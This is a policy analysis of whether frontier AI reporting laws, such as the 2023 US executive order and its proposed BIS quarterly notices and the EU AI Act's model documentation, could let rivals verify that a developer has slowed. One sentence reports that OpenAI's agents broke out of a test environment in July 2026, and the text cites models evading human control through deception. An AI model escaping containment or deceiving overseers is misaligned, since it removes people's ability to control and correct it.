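# What frontier AI reporting laws disclose, and whether they could show that a developer has slowed

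## What it means for an AI developer to slow, and how a report could show it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union and several US states have drawn up rules for how these companies report on their models to officials or the public. The rules mostly concern severe risks, and cover what harm people could do with a model, how its developer tests it, and what has already gone wrong.

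*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. If companies agreed to slow, somebody would have to check whether they had, and the reports that developers must already file by law are an obvious place to look.

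### How models get better

Developers build a large model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer adjusts the pretrained model with chosen examples, ratings of its answers and practice on tasks, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Both stages use compute, meaning arithmetic on specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

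Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Developers run inference for customers and for their own staff, including researchers working on the next model. This internal use can begin well before the public sees the model.

More compute and better methods both generally improve a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a fixed test score takes half as much compute this year as last year, efficiency has doubled (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Effective compute combines both sources of progress in one measure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and also halves the compute needed for a given performance,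 its effective compute grows fourfold. The evaluation organisation METR used the same idea in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asking how much more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms.

Because effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, a developer that halves its training compute while tripling its efficiency has still increased its effective compute by half. Someone who saw only the training compute figure in a report would wrongly conclude that the developer had slowed.

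### Why a developer wants evidence about its rivals

A developer that slows alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that does not, and if that competitor is less careful, the world may be no safer. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic made this argument in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they wanted a scheme that would let leading developers verify that rivals had stopped or slowed, and would prevent anyone from using a joint slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

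How sure such a developer must be that its rival has slowed depends on what it could gain or lose by slowing. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival having slowed. Let *G* be what it gains by slowing rather than racing on if the rival has slowed, and *L* what it loses if the rival has not. Slowing is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the developer must be more than 50% sure that its rival has slowed. If the loss is three times the gain, it must be more than 75% sure.

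This assumes that *G* is positive, and it may not be. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so proof that a rival has slowed may encourage a developer to race rather than slow too. Evidence then helps only when combined with something else, such as a penalty for cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries in that position, with secret advances, costly monitoring and credible responses to a breach. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than the agreement is worth to it. In one worked example, the agreement is sustainable through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The time limit exists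 because compute keeps growing during a pause, so a secret effort would reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave less time to respond. The model is about states rather than companies, but it suggests that cheap, reliable reports would be worth having even between parties with strong incentives to cheat.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company paused its model training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, according to Axios. In November, Anthropic disclosed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, which seems too strong, at least for small and temporary slowdowns. Whether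 the pause or the delay counts as slowing depends on how the term is defined.

### Four things "slowing" can mean

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people propose to pace AI, "no one knows what that means." Pacing can mean at least four things, and a developer can do any one of them without the others.

A developer can slow by releasing its models later. Release dates are public, so this kind of slowing is the easiest to observe, but it is also the least informative about what happens inside the company. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives separate dates for when staff gained access to the model Mythos Preview and when it was released. A developer could lengthen that gap indefinitely while its researchers used the unreleased model to build a better one. This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the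 US frontier*, define pacing by when developers create models of a given capability, regardless of when they release them.

A developer can slow by carrying out fewer or smaller training runs. This may not delay new capabilities much if research continues, though a limit on training runs looks easy to state and check because they are large physical undertakings. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure somewhat understates the effect. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) pairs its ban on large training runs with restrictions on research, because better algorithms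 and software would otherwise keep making AI more capable. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, likewise argues that a durable halt would have to address compute, algorithms and data together.

A developer can slow its pace, the rate at which its most capable models improve, whether or not they are released. This is what "slowing" properly means when nobody qualifies it, and it is what a worried rival most wants to know about. Pace is hard to measure because capability has no natural unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses progress made outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers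 could game it.

Finally, a developer can use AI less in its own AI research. Anthropic says that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. A rule that kept new models out of research for a while could therefore slow its research noticeably. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland projects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. If the company kept that up throughout, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the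 second by about four. These projected delays are medians from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

However, a developer that reduces its use of AI in research slows by proportionally less than the reduction. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter about equally to the discovery of better methods, so labour has to rise fourfold to double the rate of discovery. Under the same assumption, halving the effective labour would cut the rate of discovery by about 30%. Overall progress would slow by even less, because training compute keeps growing.

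### Slowing is a change in a rate

It takes at least three dated measurements of a developer's best model, all on the same scale, to tell whether the developer's pace has changed. Two measurements give only the average pace between them. Even with three, the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

Anthropic, for example, measures its models by the length of software task they can complete, in terms of the time a person would need. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that. Task length therefore doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. On these three points alone, Anthropic's rate of doubling fell by a third. Yet the article that gives these figures presents them as evidence of acceleration, because the doubling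 time across AI models generally had dropped from about seven months to about four. The two findings are compatible because three models are a small sample, the oldest may have been weak for its date, and the longer record supplies a different baseline.

In a more careful analysis that used more data, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves, some straight and some bending upwards, to historical data on four capability measures. It then compared how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The same method could in principle detect a slowdown, if someone had the necessary dated measurements.

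The baseline can also be a forecast. Cotra recounts METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had recently improved about twice as fast as before. If a developer in that position cut its pace by a quarter, it would be moving slower than last month and slower than everyone expected, but still about one and a half times as fast as in the earlier period. A rival might reasonably accept or reject that as slowing, so the two sides would need to agree on the baseline beforehand.

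Reporting thresholds are a poor substitute for such measurements. A reporting threshold is a level of compute, revenue or capability above which a developer must report, and a report that a model has passed it shows little else. A developer that is speeding up and one that is slowing down may pass the same threshold in the same month. After that, each new model will be above the threshold whether it is ten times larger than the last or the same size.

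### How much a report is worth

The value of a report as evidence depends on how much more often one would see it from a developer that has slowed than from one that has not. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the developer has slowed) ÷ P(report, if it has not)

An observer can update a belief by writing it as odds and multiplying by a likelihood ratio. Here, the ratio is the probability of seeing the report if the developer has slowed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer has not. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that a rival has slowed, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the observer at 20%, however long and detailed it is. A report that is four times as likely if the rival has slowed raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%.

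Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such rivals, 20 have slowed and 80 have not. If 80% of the slowed developers and 20% of the others file a certain report, each group files 16 reports, so half the reports come from developers that have slowed. The remaining 4 slowed developers and 64 others do not file, so an observer who expected the report and did not get it should lower the estimated probability that the rival has slowed from 20% to about 6%.

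A ratio of 4 makes the developer whose gain and loss were equal indifferent. The more nervous developer, with three times as much to lose as to gain, needs a ratio above 12. Reaching 90% confidence from the same starting point requires a ratio of 36. Since the top of the fraction cannot exceed 1, a developer that has not slowed must then have less than a 3% chance of producing the same report. However detailed the report is, the ratio is at most 4 if a racing developer can file the same reassuring version one time in four.

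When the law requires every developer to file, the fact that one has filed has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any evidence must come from the filing's contents. The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Notice of a postponed launch may be strong evidence that releases are coming later but almost no evidence that the developer's pace has fallen. Ratios can be multiplied only when the reports are independent, so a company's filing and a press release that repeats it count as one report.

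### Six questions for each law

Whether a law's reports could have a likelihood ratio much above 1 comes down to six features of its design.

1. What triggers a report? The trigger may be a date in the calendar, a new model, a large training run or an accident. If only new models trigger reports, silence may mean that a developer has stopped, or that it is in the middle of its largest run yet.
2. Which quantities does the report contain? Training compute, test scores and spending on research allow an outsider to calculate something. An account of safety procedures does not.
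3. How often is it due? Three annual measurements span two years, which is a long time to wait when a developer's pace can double in one.
4. Does it cover unreleased models? If not, it bears on releases and leaves the pace inside the company to guesswork.
5. Who receives it? A rival cannot act on a filing that only a regulator can read, unless the regulator vouches for it. But publication has costs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could speed up other developers.
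6. Who checks it? Checking is what lowers the chance that a racing developer files the report of a slow one.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a report designed for this purpose, in which companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute among research, safety work and customers, and outside auditors would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the details. Each company would log its workloads in chip-hours and sort them into categories, including internal use. In their illustration, a developer that is not slowing spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable, while one that is slowing spends 20% on this and 51% on serving customers. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but estimate that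 extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%.

Even a report of the share of compute used for research would need to give the developer's total compute as well. A developer whose total compute grew 3.3-fold while its research share fell from 66% to 20% would still be using as much compute for research as before, and with better algorithms it would get more out of that compute.

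## The 2023 US executive order and its proposed quarterly reports

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. Commerce surveyed companies once, in January 2024, and in September 2024 proposed requiring quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began. The design is still worth examining because companies would have had to report training a model even if they didn't release it, and to declare their plans.

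### What section 4.2 required

The order applied to any company that was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The term covered general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gives examples such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or evading human control through deception. A model that met this definition was covered even if the company added safeguards against misuse.

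Such a company had to report "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" these models. This is the order's most promising item for detecting a slowdown. It includes models that the company never releases, and "developing" arguably covers research on better training methods, or even the use of AI in that research. But the order did not list any figures that a company had to give, such as training compute, start dates or budgets, so how much the reports revealed would have depended on what Commerce chose to ask.

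Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process, and later the finished model's weights (its parameters), against theft and tampering. These descriptions are almost useless as evidence about pace, since a developer has to guard its weights whether it is training new models quickly or has stopped training. The duty to report who owned and possessed the weights is more useful, because it would have given Commerce something like an inventory of each company's models, including those used only internally. A new entry would have shown that a new model existed, but not how much better it was than the last.

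Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it to find its flaws. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for these tests, and the reported results were to be based on that guidance. Until it appeared, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. If a developer ran the same tests on each new model, the results would provide the dated measurements on one scale needed to calculate pace. However, the interim duty covered only tests that the company had chosen to run. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had committed to categories of test but did not yet have to follow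 a common standard. Added safeguards could also make a new model's results look weaker even if the underlying model was more capable.

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they developed AI. Computing power is the only quantity that section 4.2 explicitly required in a report, and an outsider could check it against chip purchases or electricity use. But it only sets an upper limit on training compute. A developer could double its clusters to serve more customers while training less. If a developer rented chips from another company, that company would file the report, and Commerce would have to ask who was renting them.

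Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. A developer would find it harder to falsify a supplier's report than its own, but these reports would have covered only foreign customers, so they could not have served as a check on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer industry to meet the needs of national defence, because he had no new AI law to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, set out the legal argument in its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The act empowers the president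 to demand reports and records from any person, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The president can use these powers to study whether American industry can support national defence. A 2012 order had delegated the president's authority to Commerce, which then delegated it to BIS.

BIS proposed to rely on emails and written answers, though the power to inspect allows much more. Officials who could read a developer's computing logs and question its staff under oath could establish a good deal about its pace.

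The choice of law also affected the reports' purpose. BIS argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would need American AI models, and that the reports would help the government decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". If a developer had reported that it was slowing, officials might have tried to speed it up. That possibility would have given a developer that had agreed to slow a reason to be vague in its reports, though it does not in itself make the reports worse evidence.

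### What companies would have filed each quarter

Biden's order set provisional thresholds and told Commerce to update them as technology developed. BIS kept the main figures in its 2024 proposal but changed the definition of a cluster.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
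| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Network connecting the cluster's machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No single-site condition |

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Neither document specifies a precision, and the H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so 50,000 chips might have been enough. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and excluded the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros. It also proposed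 dropping the single-site condition, which would have covered clusters spread over several data centres if the links between them were fast enough.

Under the proposed rule, a company would have to notify BIS by email each quarter if it was carrying out an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months. Applicable activities were training runs above the threshold and the acquisition or construction of a cluster above it. BIS defined training to include pretraining and post-training. Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each would cover plans for the next six months, so a notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15.

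The notice would be short. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The questions would have to cover the order's items on training, weights and red-teaming, plus a catch-all that BIS added for other safety information and national security concerns. The order also required companies to report the location and power of clusters. Oddly, the list of compulsory topics leaves these out, although BIS could still ask about them.

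BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so many of the first notices would probably have concerned plans. The burden would have been light, since BIS expected all the new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 83 hours per company each quarter if there were 15.

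On behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* to using compute thresholds to trigger reporting. The objection is especially relevant to detecting a slowdown, because better methods can take a developer below a fixed threshold. If a developer needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of capability and then doubled its algorithmic efficiency, it would need only 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations and would have nothing to report, so a large run would disappear from its notices to BIS because its research had succeeded.

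### A run that fits between two reports

Suppose that a developer owns a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, and that in practice it gets 40% of the theoretical maximum speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and sometimes fail. It can reach the threshold for a training run in about a month:

useful speed = 0.4 × 10²⁰ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

time needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

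The 40% figure is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. The run would take 39 days at 30% and 23 days at 50%. The interval from April 15 to July 15 is 91 days, so at 40% the developer could complete three such runs, one after another, between two notices. Even a cluster a third as fast, which is too small to report, would finish one in 87 days.

The number of notices that fall due during a training run depends on the run's size relative to the cluster's speed. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 289 days on the original cluster, so at least three notices would fall due during the run. A cluster ten times as fast could complete the same run in about 29 days.

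A run that started on April 20 and ended on May 19 would never appear if companies had to report only what they were doing on the due date, because it would fall between the April 15 and July 15 reports. The duty to report plans largely solves this problem. The developer would have to declare the run on April 15, and also on January 15 if it had already planned it by then. Notices come every three months and look six months ahead, so a run planned far enough in advance should appear in two of them before it starts. Most runs of this size probably would, because a developer first has to reserve chips, prepare data and test its methods on smaller models.

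The proposal is ambiguous about whether a company must report a training run that it both plans and finishes between two quarterly reports. In its introduction, BIS says that companies would report activities that occurred during the quarter as well as those they planned. The draft regulation requires a notice from any company that "engages in" such activities, but its description of what the notice must identify mentions only activities planned for the next six months. If only planned activities count, a company that decided on April 16 to train a model and finished in May would never have to report the run. If past activities also count, the company would report it on July 15, eight weeks after it ended, and would answer detailed questions in mid-August or later.

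Such a delay would matter a great deal to an official who wanted to examine a dangerous model before anyone used it. It matters less for measuring pace, which anyone can calculate later if the run is recorded with the right date. The narrow reading would damage that measurement much more, because it would leave some runs out of the record.

The draft regulation also leaves unclear when an idea becomes a plan. It defines twelve terms, including "company" and "training", but not "plan". A developer with a cluster ready could put off the formal decision until just after a due date, and it would be hard to prove that executives had decided earlier.

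A pause, like a training run, can begin and end between two notices. If the rule had been in force when OpenAI paused its training in 2026, and the pause had begun after the July 15 notice and ended before the October 15 one, OpenAI would not have had to mention it in either. BIS might have learned of it from a changed start date or by asking OpenAI.

### What a cancelled plan would reveal

Comparing successive quarterly notices is the part of the proposal that comes closest to measuring a change in a developer's plans. If a developer lists a run in January and schedules it for May, then in April it has to list the run again, give it a later date or leave it out, and BIS can compare the two notices. The January plan is the developer's own forecast, so it provides a baseline from before the supposed slowdown, which an outsider would otherwise have to construct from past models or expert opinion.

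But developers abandon training runs for many reasons. Chips arrive late, a data centre lacks power, or small-scale trials suggest that the design will not work. The developer may also have found a cheaper way to build the same model, in which case it may be speeding up. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the developers that have slowed would cancel a planned run, and so would a quarter of those that have not. The likelihood ratio of a cancellation is then 2. An observer who started with a 20% chance that the developer had slowed should raise it to 33% after a cancellation, or lower it to about 14% if the developer kept to its plan. These shifts are modest, and even a developer with equal stakes on both sides would need a probability well above 33% before slowing in response.

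The ratio would probably fall further once companies learned how the system worked. A cautious legal department would list every run the company might conceivably start, because BIS could object to an omission more easily than to a planned run that never happened, and cancellations would become routine. A developer that wanted to look slow could also list runs it never meant to carry out and then withdraw them.

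A postponement is even weaker evidence of a fall in pace. If the May run moves to August, BIS knows only that one run will start three months late. If research continues in the meantime, the delay could slow overall progress very little, as Lifland's estimate for a six-week delay suggests.

BIS could ask follow-up questions about why the company had dropped the run and what the chips were now doing. If the developer answered that it had switched them to serving customers for six months, and the cluster's operating records confirmed this, the cancellation would be much better evidence of slowing than it was alone. If it had moved them to research experiments, the cancellation might show very little about whether the developer had slowed. In its comment on the proposed rule, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called quarterly reporting a good first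 step but warned that the snapshot had "limited utility without additional context". The institute was concerned with national defence and safety, but its warning applies equally to judging a developer's pace.

The proposal would also have required a company that reported an applicable activity to write to BIS in each of the next seven quarters. If it had nothing new to report, it would have had to affirm that it had no applicable activities. A developer that had stopped large training runs would therefore have told the government so repeatedly over almost two years. If the company was truthful, each affirmation would be nearly conclusive evidence that it had no run above 10²⁶ operations under way or planned for the next six months.

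A company's affirmation that it has nothing to report is weak evidence that its models are improving more slowly. Under the draft regulation, acquiring a cluster is an applicable activity but continuing to use one is not, so a developer could make the affirmation while running a cluster it already owned at full capacity on experiments or on runs below the threshold. BIS also described the affirmation inconsistently. The regulation's text refers to a company with no applicable activities, whereas the introduction refers to one with no changes since its last report, which might include a developer halfway through an enormous run.

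### The 2024 survey and the revocation

The only collection that took place was a survey. BIS says it issued this mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described the plan at a Stanford event. According to a law firm's summary of her remarks, Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), companies would have to tell the government about models that used a large amount of computing power, and about their safety testing.

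BIS did not disclose in its proposal which companies responded or what they reported, and the Defense Production Act generally requires it to keep such answers confidential. The estimate of zero to 15 companies is odd because BIS published it more than seven months after surveying the most likely candidates, yet did not say whether any of them had crossed a threshold. BIS may have been protecting their answers, or perhaps none had crossed one. The trade publication MeriTalk described the survey as a pilot. The survey could at most have provided a starting point for detecting a slowdown, because one round of answers cannot show change.

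Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later that month he signed another order telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports "on an ongoing basis" and left the proposed rule without the order it was meant to carry out. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as never finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), though the summary dates from November 2024. There appears to be no later notice finalising or formally withdrawing the rule.

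If BIS had finalised the rule in time for the first notices to be due on April 15, 2025, each company covered for the whole period would have filed seven notices by the end of October 2026. Those would have been enough to show whether large training runs were becoming more or less frequent, and the companies' answers to follow-up questions might have given the size of the runs.

Trump's revocation of the order did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a president could probably order a new survey without an AI law. The administration was still using the act in October 2026 to fund a gas pipeline and electricity lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

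The act is an unreliable basis for a long series of reports, however, because most of it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, and the power to demand reports is not among them. The same report notes that Congress did not extend the September 30, 2025 expiry date until November, so a quarterly notice due on October 15 would have fallen in the gap. Its 2026 update gives the next expiry date as September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension, apparently to December 11, the date in the neighbouring provisions. The bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

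### Voluntary review in place of reports

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, a classified process determines which models are covered, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order invokes no existing statute that would allow the government to impose licensing.

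In practice developers may have little choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Commerce made the scheme "voluntary" in name only by applying export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, news came that the government had approved a broad launch. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the administration had still not published the framework that governs these reviews.

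Such reviews concern release dates rather than the pace of development, and the government, not OpenAI, chose to delay GPT-5.6. A developer that keeps a model for internal use may never be expected to offer it for review. The 2023 order would have covered that model once the developer planned to train it, if the training run was large enough.

Commerce has continued to write AI rules, but on other subjects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, among others. It does not appear to revive reports on training in the United States. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta,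 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under Biden's order, Commerce would have learned about this use of AI only if it had interpreted the word "developing" broadly and asked about it.

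## The EU's documentation for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act requires some of the figures that Biden's order left to Commerce's discretion. Since August 2, 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market has had to record how much compute it used to train the model, how long the training took and how much energy the model uses. Records for successive models would show how quickly a developer's training runs were growing. But most of the figures are confidential, and a developer generally does not have to document a model that only its own staff use.

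The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that supply models in the EU, and calls them "providers". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute went into it. The leading developers' main models all far exceed the compute threshold.

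### Who receives what

Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it for itself or for national regulators. The provider must also give information to companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform those companies, unless the model is one "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

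The technical documentation is the most useful of these for judging pace. Annex XI of the Act lists its minimum contents:

- the model's tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters
- the main design choices in the model and its training, with the reasons for them
- the type, origin and amount of training data, and how the provider selected it
- the compute used for training, and the training time
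- the model's known or estimated energy consumption

Article 53 also mentions the results of the model's evaluation, but Annex XI requires a detailed account of them only for models with systemic risk, whose providers have further duties.

Companies that build on the model learn much less. Annex XII entitles them to the release date, the number of parameters and the type and origin of the training data, among other things, but not to the amount of compute used in training, the training time or the energy use. A rival developer could therefore become a customer and still not learn how large the training run was.

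### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the two annexes into a single form. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories may record the same information in another format. A company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

The form specifies how precise each figure must be, and the AI Office gets finer figures than anyone else. These are the entries that bear most directly on pace:

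| Entry | AI Office | National regulators, through the AI Office | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
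| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being over a trillion | The same ranges |
| Release date | Exact date | Exact date | Exact date |

Providers report compute to two significant figures, as in 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission's guidelines accept any estimate that the provider believes to be within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is meant for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a provider would probably enter the same estimate in the form. If the figures for two training runs can each be off by 30%, the second has to be about 1.86 times the first (1.3 ÷ 0.7) before an official can be certain that the second run was larger. A provider that used the same method each time would probably make similar errors, which would partly cancel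 out. The form has a field for describing the method, so an official could at least see whether it had changed.

The definition of training compute matters more than the rounding. For the most capable models, the guidelines count compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out failed experiments, tests of the finished model, and exploratory research that leads to better training methods. These exclusions make sense for estimating one model's capabilities, though they also omit the compute a developer spends on improving its algorithmic efficiency. If a developer moved half its training chips to research, its documents might show smaller training runs while its pace of progress held steady or rose.

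The training-time entry helps show how many chips the developer used at once, which the compute figure does not. In the form's own example, training lasts 90 days and takes 400,000 chip-days on Nvidia A100s and 200,000 on H100s. Dividing by 90 gives an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. But chip-days are given to only one significant figure, so an entry of 100,000 could stand for anything from 95,000 to almost 150,000. The provider also chooses which period to measure, as long as it describes that period, so training could seem to lengthen merely because the provider had begun to include post-training.

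National regulators get the energy figure at full precision but compute only to the nearest power of ten. On the same kind of chip, twice the energy means roughly twice the compute, so energy would show them changes in compute more precisely. The comparison becomes unreliable when a provider switches to more efficient chips, and the provider can leave the energy entry blank if its hardware or cloud supplier does not give it the necessary information.

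The AI Office can check some entries against each other. The guidelines give an approximation for the training compute of some large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If a provider reported much more compute than the formula gives, it might have used a lot of compute for post-training or for generating synthetic data, and an official could ask about this. The formula does not work for every design, though. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for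 standard methods. Article 53 empowers the Commission to prescribe methods for measuring compute and energy, which providers would otherwise choose themselves, so that the documents are comparable and verifiable.

Two other parts of the form could help explain a change in pace. Providers describe their training process in a recommended 400 words and the reasons for their main choices in another 200. These descriptions might reveal a new method but would not show how much it had improved efficiency. Providers also report the compute needed to run the model on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. If a provider kept the task the same, these figures would show whether its newer models needed less compute to run, but they would reveal little about whether those models were more capable.

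### When entries change

Signatories must have the documentation ready when they put the model on the market and update it to reflect "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model, rather than on a quarterly or annual schedule. They keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years from the model's release, and each form carries a date and version number. Companies building on the model can request further information and should normally receive it within 14 days. The AI Office sets its own deadlines for the information it requests.

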